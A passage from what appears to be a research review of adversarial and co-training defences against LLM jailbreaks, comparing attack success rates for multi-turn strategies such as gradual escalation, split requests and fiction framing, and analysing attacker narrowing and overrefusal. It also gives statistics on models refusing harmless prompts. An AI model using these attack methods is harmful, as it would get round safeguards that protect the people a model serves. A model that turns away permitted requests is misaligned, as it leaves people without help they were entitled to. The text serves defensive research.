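| Harmless prompts answered | 93.0% | 87.5% | 78.8% | 53.1% | 93.3% |

*Attack success rates from Miah and colleagues. A dagger marks an attack that supplied training conversations for that defender. The last row averages two tests of overrefusal.*

The defender's average failure rate fell from 65% to 20% on the two new attacks and from 79% to 13% on the five familiar ones. This is the best evidence that training on dialogues can protect against strategies outside the training set. The defender also still answered as many harmless prompts as the original model. The same training gave similar results on Qwen3-8B, where FITD's success rate fell from 89.9% to 15.0% and AMA's from 31.7% to 19.2%.

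Robustness also transferred from multi-turn training to single-turn attacks, the opposite direction from DACE's transfer. The Llama model was trained only against multi-turn attacks, but AutoDAN-Turbo's single-message attacks then succeeded on 38.3% of goals, down from 90.8%, with ten attempts per goal.

It is unclear how new the held-out attacks were. FITD ("foot in the door") gradually increases what the user asks for, as Crescendo does. Miah and colleagues group the two together, and gradual escalation is one of the 11 signs their defender learns to look for. AMA was probably the harder test, and the improvement on it was smaller.

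The ICON row shows that conclusions about transfer can depend heavily on which attacks a team holds out. ICON places a harmful request inside an authoritative-looking setting. Its success rate fell to 1.7% against the defender that had trained on it, but stayed between 65% and 80% against the other three defenders in the table. If Miah and colleagues had held out ICON instead of FITD, they might have reached a much less favourable conclusion.

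STAIR resisted FITD and AMA almost as well as Miah and colleagues' defender did, even though its training included no dialogues. But it answered only 53% of the harmless prompts, so part of its resistance may come from a general tendency to refuse.

X-Guard was trained against X-Teaming, but it also gave some protection against other attacks. X-Teaming succeeded 36% less often against X-Guard than against the original model, and six attacks not used in training succeeded 42% less often on average. This partly offsets the earlier finding that each dialogue dataset protected best against the attack that generated it. The protection was still modest, since Chain-of-Attacks reached 79% of its goals against X-Guard.

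*MultiBreak* offers weaker evidence of the same kind. X-Boundary and another existing defence made its new multi-turn prompts succeed less often, particularly for cyber intrusion, fraud and weapons, but some attacks still succeeded on every model tested.

### Longer conversations than the ones in training

A defender may also face conversations much longer than any it trained on. Only one experiment with a trained defender seems to test this, and it changes the escalation strategy at the same time.

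*Reflections and Fragments* trained attackers and defenders on three-turn conversations in which the attacker splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. It then tested the defenders against Crescendo, which could take up to ten steps forward and, after refusals, back up and rephrase up to ten times. Each test used 260 harmful goals, and the attacker was the untrained version of the same model.

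| Model | Split requests, three turns | Crescendo, up to ten steps | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.4% → 7.3% | 28% → 27% | 1.4% → 6.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 42.1% → 36.2% | 73% → 61% | 0.1% → 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.0% → 3.8% | 6.5% → 5.8% | not given |

*Attack success rates before and after training, with goals from WildJailbreak. The last column comes from the split-request test.*

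Qwen's training halved the success rate of split requests but had no measurable effect on Crescendo's. Gemma's defender showed a statistically significant improvement against Crescendo. DeepSeek was already hard to jailbreak before training, so its result is little evidence of whether robustness carries over.

This may be partly because Qwen refused more often from the first turn onwards after training, whereas Gemma's extra refusals came later in the conversation. If Crescendo's opening questions are harmless, a model that has learned to refuse later has a better chance of stopping the attack than one that has learned to refuse early. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two models. Gemma also refused about one in ten harmless prompts after training, so greater caution could account for some of its improvement.

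The experiment can't show whether Qwen's training failed to transfer because Crescendo is a different strategy or because the conversations were longer. To find out, the researchers would have to split requests over ten or twenty turns and keep everything else the same. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra against held-out multi-turn attackers doesn't separate these two causes either.

There is a theoretical reason to expect defenses to be less reliable in long conversations. *Reflections and Fragments* considers a message that deserves an answer in one conversation but would complete something harmful in another, such as the café owner's request for a review by a retired couple. A defender that reads only the latest message can't tell the two cases apart. Reading any fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve the problem in general, because the message that revealed the purpose may have come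 earlier.

The defender needs a running record of whatever bears on safety, and the paper proves that under certain assumptions a perfect record can permit both complete safety and useful answers. Such a record may need to distinguish many situations. For example, tracking which of 20 relevant fragments have already appeared means distinguishing about a million combinations, though 20 yes-or-no notes are enough to record which combination has occurred. Making the record reliable is harder, because a defender can learn a good record from labelled examples and still miss a rare dangerous history, which an attacker can then seek out.

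Chat models usually have the whole conversation available, so the theorem doesn't imply that they must fail. But it does show why training on three-turn conversations may not be enough, because a defender can do well on them without learning to connect a request with something the user said thirty messages earlier.

### Two explanations for weak transfer

Robustness may fail to carry over to a new escalation strategy for either of two reasons. Training could cover too few conversation histories, so that the new strategy puts the defender in a situation it never encountered in training, which is also an argument for training on dialogues. Refusals could also depend on surface cues that the new strategy avoids, such as certain subjects, phrases or framings, which is also an argument for reasoning about consequences.

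The deletion experiment by He and colleagues supports the first explanation, since changing only the history was often enough to make the answer safe. Miah and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since their defender trained on a wide range of histories and transferred fairly well.

But an attack may depend on only part of the conversation. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that successful attacks still worked, on average, with only about half of the user's messages. TRACE also made multi-turn attacks succeed less often without training on any conversation histories, which suggests that training doesn't always have to cover them.

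Research on detection gives some support to the view that trained models rely on surface cues when they refuse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) examines GradSafe, a detector that looks for a pattern typical of unsafe single prompts in a model's gradients. GradSafe worked on multi-turn attacks written by people, and it worked best when it read only the latest user message, so those attacks evidently contained warning signs in individual messages. Against automated Crescendo attacks, it did worse than chance, scoring 0.305 at three turns when chance is 0.5, because it rated the messages in successful attacks as safer than ordinary conversations. This happened even though nobody had designed the attacks to fool GradSafe. A model whose refusals depended on similar signs would fail in the same way, though a detector's failure doesn't prove that trained models depend on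 them.

Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that the collections of attacks used in adversarial training generally are small enough for models to overfit to their particular patterns. Such overfitting may explain ICON's success against X-Guard, Red-Queen-Guard and STAIR, though NBF, a filter tested alongside them, limited ICON's success rate to 7.5%.

Miah and colleagues argue that their own defender avoids the problem. The defender noted signs of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and 85% by the seventh, but almost never in harmless ones. This comparison would be more convincing if the harmless conversations clearly covered the same dangerous subjects. The ordinary dialogues in their training data were about non-sensitive topics, so a defender could distinguish them from attacks by subject alone.

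An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the history and the final request independently. Every final request would be recognisably harmful even without the history, so that the defender always has grounds to refuse.

| Final request | Conversation before it | If histories are the problem | If surface cues are the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worded like the training attacks | Like those in training | Refuses | Refuses |
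| Worded like the training attacks | Long and unfamiliar | Often helps | Refuses |
| Worded in a new way | Like those in training | Refuses | Often helps |
| Worded in a new way | Long and unfamiliar | Often helps | Often helps |

Ordinary tests of new strategies mostly fall in the bottom row, where both explanations predict the same result. Tests in the two middle rows would distinguish between them. If the defender often helped in both of those rows, it would have both problems.

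For this measurement, every defender should receive the same stored conversations, including the assistant's replies. If each defender wrote its own replies, the conversations would differ between defenders, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of the wording. Each harmful conversation also needs a harmless counterpart of the same length and on the same subject, to detect defenders that refuse because a conversation is long or sensitive.

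A second stage would test the remedy. Researchers could train two copies of one model on equal numbers of examples. One copy would see familiar requests after many kinds of conversation history, while the other would see many wordings of requests after familiar histories. An adaptive attacker would then target both copies with a strategy that neither had seen. Miah and colleagues' data would already support a simpler version, in which researchers train five defenders, each with a different one of the five attacks left out. The defender trained without ICON would be the most informative.

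## Whether the trained attacker becomes too narrow

In co-training, the attacker determines what the defender trains on. If the attacker keeps using the same few strategies, the defender is unlikely to learn anything that carries over to new ones. The usual reward encourages this narrowing because it depends only on whether attacks succeed, regardless of how varied they are.

### How a small advantage takes over

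Suppose an attacker uses two kinds of attack, A and B, equally often. A succeeds 30% of the time and B 20%, so 60% of the successful attacks are A. If training makes the attacker reproduce its successes, A's share of all attacks rises to 60% in the next round, and the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.5 every round. A makes up 88% of the attacks after five rounds and 98% after ten, even though B's success rate is still two thirds of A's.

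The defender now sees mostly A and learns to refuse it. The attacker should then switch to B, but it has almost stopped trying B. If B makes up 2% of its attacks, a group of 16 attacks on the same goal contains no B about 72% of the time, and GRPO gives the attacker no learning signal when every attack in a group fails. If the attacker eventually switches, the defender may lose its resistance to A while training against B.

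*DACE* calls the attacker's problem strategy collapse and defines it by entropy. Let $p_k$ be the share of attacks that use strategy $k$, out of $K$ possible strategies. The entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k,$$

which is largest, at $\ln K$, when the attacker uses every strategy equally often. The attacker has collapsed if $H/\ln K$ falls below a chosen threshold and a few strategies dominate. The quantity $e^H$ is easier to picture, because it gives the number of equally common strategies that would have the same entropy. In the example, this effective number falls from 2 to about 1.1 in ten rounds.

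The defender's problem is forgetting, the loss of resistance to attacks it had earlier learned to refuse. *DACE* takes the attacks that succeeded at training step $t_0$ and measures how much their success rate has changed by a later step $t$:

$$F(t_0,t)=\text{average of }\left[\text{ASR}_t(x)-\text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\right].$$

A value of $F$ above some tolerance counts as forgetting. This formula can miss obvious cases because it is computed on attacks that had just succeeded, so their success rate starts high and has little room to rise. Suppose a set of attacks succeeds 80% of the time at step 100, 5% at step 200 and 40% at step 300. The defender has clearly forgotten something since step 200, but $F(100,300)$ is −40 points. A better baseline would be the success rate just after the defender learned to refuse the attacks.

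### How far trained attackers narrow

Liu and colleagues found that an attacker used a narrower range of tactics when it trained against a fixed defender than when both trained together in self-play. They had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 with the fixed defender and 4.6 in self-play. The attacker facing the fixed defender was also supposed to keep each seed prompt's label as harmful or harmless when rewriting it, but only about 60% of its rewrites did.

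Self-play clearly helped, though 4.6 out of 35 tactics is still not many. Other experiments suggest that co-training slows the narrowing without stopping it. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, co-trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker with a Phi-4-mini defender in three runs, rewarding the attacker only for success. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the attacks on each goal differed in meaning only 61% to 63% as much as the untrained attacker's had. Meanwhile, the success rate of the attacker's first attempts against the untrained defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

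The narrowing took time to appear. In two of the runs, the spread first grew to 141% and 166% of its starting value, and no run met Tava's criterion for narrowing at 8 or 16 attacker updates. A shorter experiment could easily have led researchers to conclude that co-training preserves variety.

Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) investigates why attackers narrow. After 12 updates, an attacker facing a frozen defender had kept 49.6% of its spread, and one facing a learning defender had kept 89.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and attackers in the earlier co-trained runs had kept less than 89.1% after 12 updates. Even after 24 updates, though, those attackers had narrowed less than the one facing the frozen defender had after 12.

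The success data fit the example of A and B. From the first update onwards, successful attacks were less varied than attacks overall. An attack that resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 points more likely to succeed than one that resembled an earlier failure, even just after the defender was updated. The size of the attacker's updates made little difference. Tava concludes that the success-only reward is the likely source of the narrowing, but did not test this by changing the reward. Each defender update was also small, at about 12 optimisation steps, so a defender that learned faster might have pushed the attacker to vary more.

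Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO's attacker also settled on a few framings. They tried two remedies that act on token entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. One remedy adds a reward for unpredictability in the first five tokens of the attack. The other, OPEFO, adjusts the training on individual tokens to keep the overall entropy steady. They trained three attackers for 200 steps and compared them:

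| | No remedy | Entropy reward | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average difference in meaning | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy reward made the attacks slightly more varied but less successful, and a somewhat larger reward made the attacker write nonsense. In the samples the researchers read, the attacker without a remedy and the one with OPEFO almost always presented the request as material for a novel. The attacker with the entropy reward also used documentaries and training courses, which are much the same idea. An attacker can make its wording less predictable without changing its strategy, just as the café owner could phrase the staff-training excuse in a hundred ways.

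All three attackers in this comparison faced GPT-4.1, which was not being trained, so the figures don't show how the remedies would work when the attacker and defender are trained together. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that their attacker's narrowness may explain why their defender remained weak against the DAN prompts, but they did not test this by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

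MAGIC's attacker failed in a different way. *DACE* tested it with 600 harmful requests on four models it hadn't trained against. The untrained attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time on average. MAGIC's attacker reached 43.9% at step 150 but fell to 14.33% by step 300, when it did worse than the untrained attacker on all four models. *DACE* attributes the fall to collapse. But the test measured how often attacks succeeded, not how varied they were, so the attacker may instead have drifted towards harmless prompts, which MAGIC's rewards don't prevent.

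A rising success rate can also hide a weakening attacker. *CHASE* scored attacks with StrongREJECT, which gives no credit for a refusal and otherwise rates how convincing and specific the harmful reply is:

| Round | Replies that weren't refusals | Convincingness, out of 5 | StrongREJECT score, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 4.79 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 62% | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 76% | 2.38 | 0.22 |

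*Averages over two sets of harmful requests, from the results in CHASE.*

The attacker avoided refusals more often each round, but got less help with harmful requests. This is a loss of quality, but not necessarily of variety. Meanwhile, the defender kept improving. The average StrongREJECT score of five other attack methods fell from 0.479 before training to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 over the three rounds.

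There are also signs of narrowing. Even without templates, CHASE's attacker converged on fiction and role play. After the first round, its defender answered 96% of XSTest's safe questions about the privacy of public figures but only 8% of those set in a harmless context such as a game or story. A narrow attacker can apparently teach a defender to refuse a whole style of request, even when the request is harmless.

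### Rewarding the attacker for trying other strategies

*DACE* rewards variety in strategies directly. It defines a grid of 120 cells by crossing 12 categories of harm with ten styles of attack, such as role play or technical jargon. The attacker first trains on about 40,000 examples spread over the grid, so that it can name a cell and write an attack to match. Each round of co-training then works as follows:

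1. The attacker names a cell and writes its attack.
2. It earns the usual reward for beating the defender, plus a coverage reward for choosing a cell with few attacks in an archive of past successes. The coverage reward is halved if the attack fails.
3. New successful attacks enter the archive.
4. The defender trains on batches of 64 new attacks and 32 old ones from the archive.
5. The results for the old attacks update an estimate of how dangerous each one still is, and attacks that no longer seem dangerous leave the archive.

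The coverage reward compares the entropy an attack adds to the archive with the most that any attack could add:

$$R_{\text{div}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{H(\text{archive with the attack})-H(\text{archive})}{\text{largest gain available from any cell}}\right).$$

Without the division, the reward would shrink as the archive grew, because one more attack hardly changes a large collection. Take an invented grid of four cells and ten archived attacks:

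| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archived attacks | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage reward for one more success | 0 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 1 |

The attacker gets no extra reward for repeating its most common strategy in different words. It could in principle get around this by labelling a common attack as a rare one, but a check with an independent classifier, which agreed with about 95% of the attacker's labels, found no sign of this.

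The replay part has to decide which old attacks are worth practising on. For each one, *DACE* keeps a count $s$ of replays in which the defender failed and a count $f$ of replays in which it held. A replay counts as a failure if any of four replies is unsafe. The chance that the attack still works then has a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, with parameters $1+s$ and $1+f$. Its mean is

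$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

A new successful attack starts with $s=1$ and $f=0$, so its estimate is 2/3. Both counts shrink by 10% at the start of each round because earlier results are less informative once the defender has changed. This leaves the attack with $s=0.9$ and $f=0$. If the defender faces it again and all four replies are safe, $f$ becomes 1 and the estimate falls to $1.9/3.9\approx0.49$. If any reply is unsafe, $s$ rises to 1.9 instead and the estimate rises to about 0.74.

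An attack leaves the archive only when its estimate is below 0.45 and its two counts add up to more than 2, so one successful defense is not enough to remove it. If the defender resists the attack again in the next round, the counts become $s=0.81$ and $f=1.9$, the estimate drops to about 0.38, and the attack leaves the archive.

*DACE* chooses the 32 old attacks for a batch by Thompson sampling. It draws a random value from each attack's Beta distribution and takes the attacks with the highest draws. This tends to select attacks that probably still work, along with some that have little evidence either way. For instance, an attack with one failure and one success has the same estimate, 0.5, as an attack with nine of each. But its distribution is about twice as wide, so it is more likely to produce a very high draw and be tested again.

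### How much variety the grid produces

In the last 15 steps of training, DACE's attacker used 88.33% of the cells, compared with 45.83% for MAGIC's. The entropies were much closer, at 3.457 and 3.382. These correspond to about 32 and 29 effective strategies, so most of DACE's extra cells must have held few attacks. By the paper's measure of collapse, the two attackers were almost equally varied. The comparison may also understate MAGIC's variety, because it excludes MAGIC's attacks that matched no cell.

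The archive was more varied than the attacker's latest output and had about 74 effective strategies at the end. A third of the defender's practice came from the archive, so the defender may have seen more variety than a comparison of the attackers suggests.

To see what each part contributed, *DACE* removed them one at a time from training on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Cells filled | Effective strategies | Old attacks that still worked | WildJailbreak attacks that worked |
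|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 75 | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| No coverage reward | 34.7% | 12 | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| No replay | 99.1% | 70 | 24.5% | 16.0% |
| No initial training on examples | 95.0% | 65 | 9.7% | 30.1% |

*The two middle columns describe the archive at step 300 and attacks archived around step 100 that researchers tried again on the final defender. Effective strategies are calculated from the published entropies. Each row is one training run.*

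The coverage reward keeps the attacker from collapsing onto a narrow set of attacks, while replay keeps the defender from forgetting old ones, and neither can replace the other. The full method's defender fails on only 7.3% of old attacks, partly because it remembers some of them from repeated training. In a separate check using new attacks from earlier versions of the attacker, no later defender failed on more than 1.88% of them.

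### Whether variety inside the grid helps outside it

Filling more cells doesn't reliably make the defender harder to attack. The version without initial training filled 95% of the cells and forgot little, but its defender failed on 30.1% of WildJailbreak's attacks, compared with 19.8% for MAGIC's. The version without the coverage reward filled only about a third of the cells, yet its defender failed half as often. *DACE* explains that without the initial examples, the attacker was weaker and more erratic. The defender may learn less from varied but weak attacks than from strong attacks that are less varied.

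Liu and colleagues' results also indicate that an attacker that responds to the defender can be useful even when its attacks aren't very varied. When they removed the attacker's private reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of any method they compared. Yet the resulting Qwen2.5-14B defender failed on only 30.8% of WildJailbreak's attacks, compared with 27.2% for self-play with reasoning and 51.4% for training on stored attacks.

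The benefit of DACE's extra variety also depends on which model judges the responses. The WildJailbreak rates above come from Qwen3Guard, which also supplied the training reward. When *DACE* used WildGuard as the judge, DACE's defender failed 25.7% of the time and MAGIC's failed 46.7%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rates were 25.7% and 26.2%, so DACE's advantage nearly disappeared on WildJailbreak, though DACE kept a clearer lead on HarmBench.

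*CHASE* offers better evidence that the choice of training attacks matters. It trained a second defender in the same way, but on attacks from PAIR instead of its own attacker. That defender reduced the average StrongREJECT score across five attack methods by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the original. It did much better than the original against PAIR but worse against the other methods. *CHASE* did not measure how varied the two sets of training attacks were, so the result could also reflect differences in their strength or their similarity to the test attacks.

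DACE's grid is also limited because people chose its categories and every cell describes a single message. The attacker earns no coverage reward for an attack that fits no cell, although the defender still trains on it if it succeeds. The café owner's strategy of splitting up a request has no cell of its own because it depends on the order of the messages. This may be why DACE helped less against X-Teaming than against single-turn methods.

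Extending the grid to conversations would not be simple. Choosing one of ten styles at each of five turns gives 100,000 possible sequences, far more than the 4,000 attacks that DACE's archive can hold. A usable grid would have to classify conversations by their overall strategy, such as gradual escalation or splitting a request into parts, and someone would have to decide in advance which strategies count as different.

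## Whether overrefusal is the price of robustness

A model can resist attacks of every kind, including kinds it never trained on, just by refusing more often, but it then refuses more harmless requests too. Training can also make a model better at recognising harm, which need not increase these mistaken refusals. A simple decision rule shows the difference.

### A rule for ambiguous requests

Suppose that helping with a request is worth 1 if the request is harmless and costs $c$ if it is harmful, while refusing is worth 0 either way. If the chance of harm is $p$, helping is worth $(1-p)-pc$ on average. This is negative when

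$$p>\frac{1}{1+c},$$

so the model should refuse once the chance of harm passes that threshold. The threshold is 50% if $c=1$, 10% if $c=9$ and 0.1% if $c=999$.

A reward function implies a threshold even if its designers never chose one. With equal weights in Self-RedTeam's game, refusing a harmful prompt gives the defender 4 more reward than helping with it, and answering a harmless prompt gives 2 more than refusing it, so $c=2$ and the threshold is one third. This is why the attacker in the café game did best by playing the dishonest owner a third of the time, since refusing and answering then give the defender the same expected reward.

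The mix of training prompts also affects overrefusal. Half of Self-RedTeam's seed prompts are harmful. If a phrase is twice as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, a training prompt containing it has a two-thirds chance of being harmful, and the defender should refuse. In a service where one conversation in 1,000 is malicious, a conversation containing the same phrase has only about a 0.2% chance of being malicious. A model that responds to such phrases in deployment as it did in training will refuse far too often.

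Lowering the threshold forces a trade-off, because the model refuses more harmless requests along with more harmful ones. Improving its estimate of $p$ can reduce both harmful compliance and needless refusals. A model that declines every request for a sample review has lowered its threshold. One that takes the café owner's opening message into account has a better estimate, and can refuse that owner while still helping a writing teacher.

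### What extra refusals buy

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with TRACE at several strengths of its gradient penalty, and measured how often each version refused XSTest's safe prompts.

| Version | Safe prompts refused | Mean multi-turn attack success | Points of refusal per point of attack success removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.48% | 59.87% | |
| Weakest penalty | 12.15% | 31.32% | 0.2 |
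| Default penalty | 17.23% | 27.14% | 1.2 |
| Stronger penalty | 22.93% | 25.61% | 3.7 |
| Strongest penalty | 47.52% | 23.63% | 12.5 |

*The last column compares each row with the one above it, and is calculated from Li and colleagues' results.*

On this model, the first step removed nearly half of the successful attacks and added fewer than seven points of refusals. The last step more than doubled the refusals and lowered attack success by only two points.

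A model that refuses more safe prompts isn't necessarily more robust. Li and colleagues used seven other methods to train models on the same requests. Six of the resulting models refused between 10% and 13% of the safe prompts, about twice as many as the original model, but their mean multi-turn attack success rates stayed within two percentage points of the original's. W-DOOR refused 11.75% of the safe prompts, almost the same share as TRACE with the weakest penalty, but attacks succeeded against it 59.28% of the time.

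Tests of general ability wouldn't have revealed the problem. The score on MMLU fell by less than two points between the first and last rows of the table. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and Li and colleagues scored it from the probabilities the model gave to each option, so the model could not refuse.

The most extreme overrefusal appears in Liu and colleagues' comparison with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal representations during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method cut the success rate of DAN prompts from 54% to 1%, but it also cut compliance with XSTest's safe prompts from 92.4% to 0.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, compliance fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. Circuit breaking cut DAN's success rate on the same Llama model to 5% without lowering XSTest compliance, so most of the reduction against DAN didn't require refusing more safe prompts.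 However, circuit breaking was weaker against some other attacks.

Training against a stronger attacker made AdvGRPO's defender safer but also made it refuse more harmless prompts. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one, the defender answered 88.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 95.6%. Before any training, it had answered 99.2%. XSTest compliance also dropped, from 95.6% to 93.6%, but repeated runs of the method varied by about that much.

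One plausible reason for the larger drop is that WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are worded like attacks. AdvGRPO's attacker disguises only harmful requests, so the defender may learn to treat disguise as a sign of harm. DARWIN's guard did this when its harmless training prompts were not disguised. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try disguising harmless prompts, so this explanation is untested for their defender.

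### Moving the threshold or telling prompts apart

Self-RedTeam disguises harmless prompts and rewards its attacker for provoking a false refusal. XSTest compliance rose on four of the five models that Liu and colleagues trained, but compliance with WildJailbreak's disguised harmless prompts fell on all five. It fell by one to five points on the four ordinary models and by almost 19 points on a Llama model whose refusals had been removed before training.

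A measure from signal detection theory can help separate the two effects. Imagine that a model gives every prompt a suspicion score and refuses above some threshold, and that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

$$d'=z(\text{share of harmless prompts answered})-z(\text{attack success rate}),$$

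where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves $d'$ alone. A larger $d'$ means that the model tells the two kinds of prompt apart better.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless prompts answered | Attacks succeeding | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98.4% | 67.5% | 1.7 |
| Circuit breaking | 89.2% | 31.2% | 1.7 |
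| Latent adversarial training | 82.4% | 13.8% | 2.0 |
| Self-play without reasoning | 52.8% | 2.4% | 2.0 |
| Training on stored attacks | 95.2% | 34.5% | 2.1 |
| Self-play with reasoning | 85.2% | 14.0% | 2.1 |
| Self-play with reasoning and ordinary examples | 93.6% | 21.4% | 2.3 |

*Both rates are for WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, from Liu and colleagues. The last column is calculated from them.*

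Liu and colleagues credit hidden reasoning with restoring Llama's compliance with harmless requests from 52.8% to 93.6%. Reasoning alone raised it to 85.2%, and the rest of the gain came after they added ordinary supervised examples. Attack success also rose at each step, from 2.4% to 14.0% and then 21.4%. By this measure, reasoning mostly made the model more likely to answer harmful and harmless prompts alike, and the full method was somewhat better at distinguishing them.

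Across the table as a whole, too, most kinds of training improved the separation a little, but the large differences in compliance come mainly from how suspicious a prompt must seem before each model refuses. The measure is rough, because real suspicion scores may not follow bell curves and a model can answer a harmful prompt safely without refusing it. Differences of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

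Better evidence that training can lower both errors comes from Miah and colleagues, whose defender weighs an innocent and a harmful reading of each conversation. They trained it in two stages, and the second stage improved it in both respects:

| Stage | Mean multi-turn attack success | PHTest prompts answered | XSTest safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 29.0% | 85.8% | 94.4% |
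| After reinforcement learning | 14.5% | 93.0% | 93.6% |

On PHTest, a set of 2,077 harmless prompts that look harmful, the share of prompts that the defender didn't fully answer halved, as did the attack success rate. Changing the refusal threshold alone can't lower both rates, because it reduces one by raising the other.

The reinforcement learning stage included harmless dialogues on sensitive subjects. Miah and colleagues took harmless prompts from OR-Bench and wrote up to three earlier exchanges that gradually approach the sensitive question. A defender trained on these dialogues can't treat escalation alone as proof of harm. This stage also introduced new rewards, so the dialogues may account for only part of any reduction in overrefusal.

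A separate reward for helpfulness also seems to help prevent overrefusal. Kim and Kumar use one in SEAR, and AdvGRPO gives its defender one on harmless requests. AdvGRPO's average XSTest compliance over three runs was 95.6%, the same as before training, even though far fewer attacks succeeded. But none of the ablations by Bullwinkel and colleagues removed this reward, so its contribution is unknown.

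Some models already have the information they need to refuse less. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, asked Qwen3-8B how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. The model refused, but "Sure" was still among its five most likely opening tokens, at 0.41%. Their method, AdaCD, needs no training and changes how the model chooses the first few tokens of a reply:

1. It computes the model's next-token probabilities twice, once for the plain request and once with a system prompt telling the model to refuse.
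2. The difference between the two shows which tokens belong to a refusal.
3. If both versions favour the same token, and the plain version is nearly as confident, AdaCD makes the refusal tokens more likely.
4. Otherwise it makes them less likely.

The average false refusal rate across three overrefusal tests fell from 32.6% to 16.6% on Llama-3-8B, from 41.2% to 33.0% on Gemma-2-9B, and from 14.8% to 7.9% on Qwen3-8B. The refusal rate for malicious requests changed by less than 0.25 percentage points on each model.

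However, those malicious requests were easy, since the unmodified models already refused more than 99% of them. A multi-turn attack is designed to lower the model's confidence that it should refuse, and AdaCD suppresses refusals when that confidence is low. The main experiments didn't include such an attack, so AdaCD may reduce robustness in a way they didn't measure.

### How far the tests disagree

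An overrefusal rate means little without the name of the test. In Qi, Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the unmodified Llama-3-8B refused 5.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, 25.3% in a similar set called OKTest and 67.2% in OR-Bench. The Llama model with latent adversarial training answered almost none of XSTest's safe prompts but 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless ones. A model trained by self-play without reasoning showed the opposite pattern, answering 98.5% of the safe prompts in XSTest but 52.8% of the harmless ones in WildJailbreak. A developer who used only one of these two tests could have missed one of these failures.

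Different teams can get different results on the same test. Liu and colleagues report that their Qwen2.5-7B defender, trained with Self-RedTeam, answers 96.0% of XSTest's safe prompts, but Paulus and colleagues measured 82.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the lower figure, along with 81.2% for AdvGame, and compared both with their own 95.6% for AdvGRPO. AdvGRPO's apparent lead over AdvGame is about as large as the disagreement over Self-RedTeam, so that lead may come from differences in how the teams measured.

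Like XSTest, other overrefusal tests have become too easy for strong models. Jordan collected 5,914 harmless prompts from overrefusal benchmarks, sent them to six models in fresh conversations, and found that the classic test sets were close to saturated.

### Rare attacks and severe harms

Equal changes in attack success and benign compliance affect very different numbers of people. Suppose that 0.1% of a million conversations are malicious, and that a new training method lowers attack success by 16 points and benign compliance by five. The method stops 160 of the 1,000 malicious conversations but causes refusals in another 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones. That is about 312 added refusals for each attack stopped, so the method is worthwhile only if $c$ is above about 312.

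This calculation assumes that the five-point loss applies to all harmless conversations. Overrefusal tests use harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, and most people never send one. If only 2% of harmless conversations contain such a prompt, the method interrupts 999 harmless conversations, or about six for each harmful conversation stopped. The benchmarks don't measure that share, although assuming 2% instead of 100% makes the number of interruptions fifty times smaller.

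The severity of the harm can matter even more. If helping with fake reviews does 20 times as much damage as a harmless answer does good, the model should refuse once the chance of harm passes about 5%. For help that could lead to mass deaths, the ratio $c$ might be a million or more, and a one-in-a-million chance would be enough to justify refusing. The method in the example would be worthwhile for preventing mass deaths at either six or 312 interruptions per attack stopped, but for fake reviews only at six.

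A single threshold for every subject therefore makes little sense. A model can refuse readily on the few subjects where the harm could be extreme and give users the benefit of the doubt on the rest. This burdens people with honest reasons to work on the dangerous subjects, such as the biologists whom Claude Fable 5's safeguards interrupted. If the attacker can try again or find the same help elsewhere, refusing prevents less harm than the example suggests, which lowers the effective value of $c$.

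Partial answers mean the model less often has to choose between refusing an honest user and helping a malicious one. Suppose a full answer is worth 1 if the user is honest and −9 if the user is malicious, a more general answer is worth 0.6 and −1, and a refusal is worth 0. The model should then answer fully when the chance that the user is malicious is below about 5%, give the general answer up to 37.5%, and refuse above that. Without the general answer, it would have to refuse above 10%. Safe completions and the cautious replies available to Miah and colleagues' defender both provide this middle option.

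### Harmless conversations and mistaken refusals

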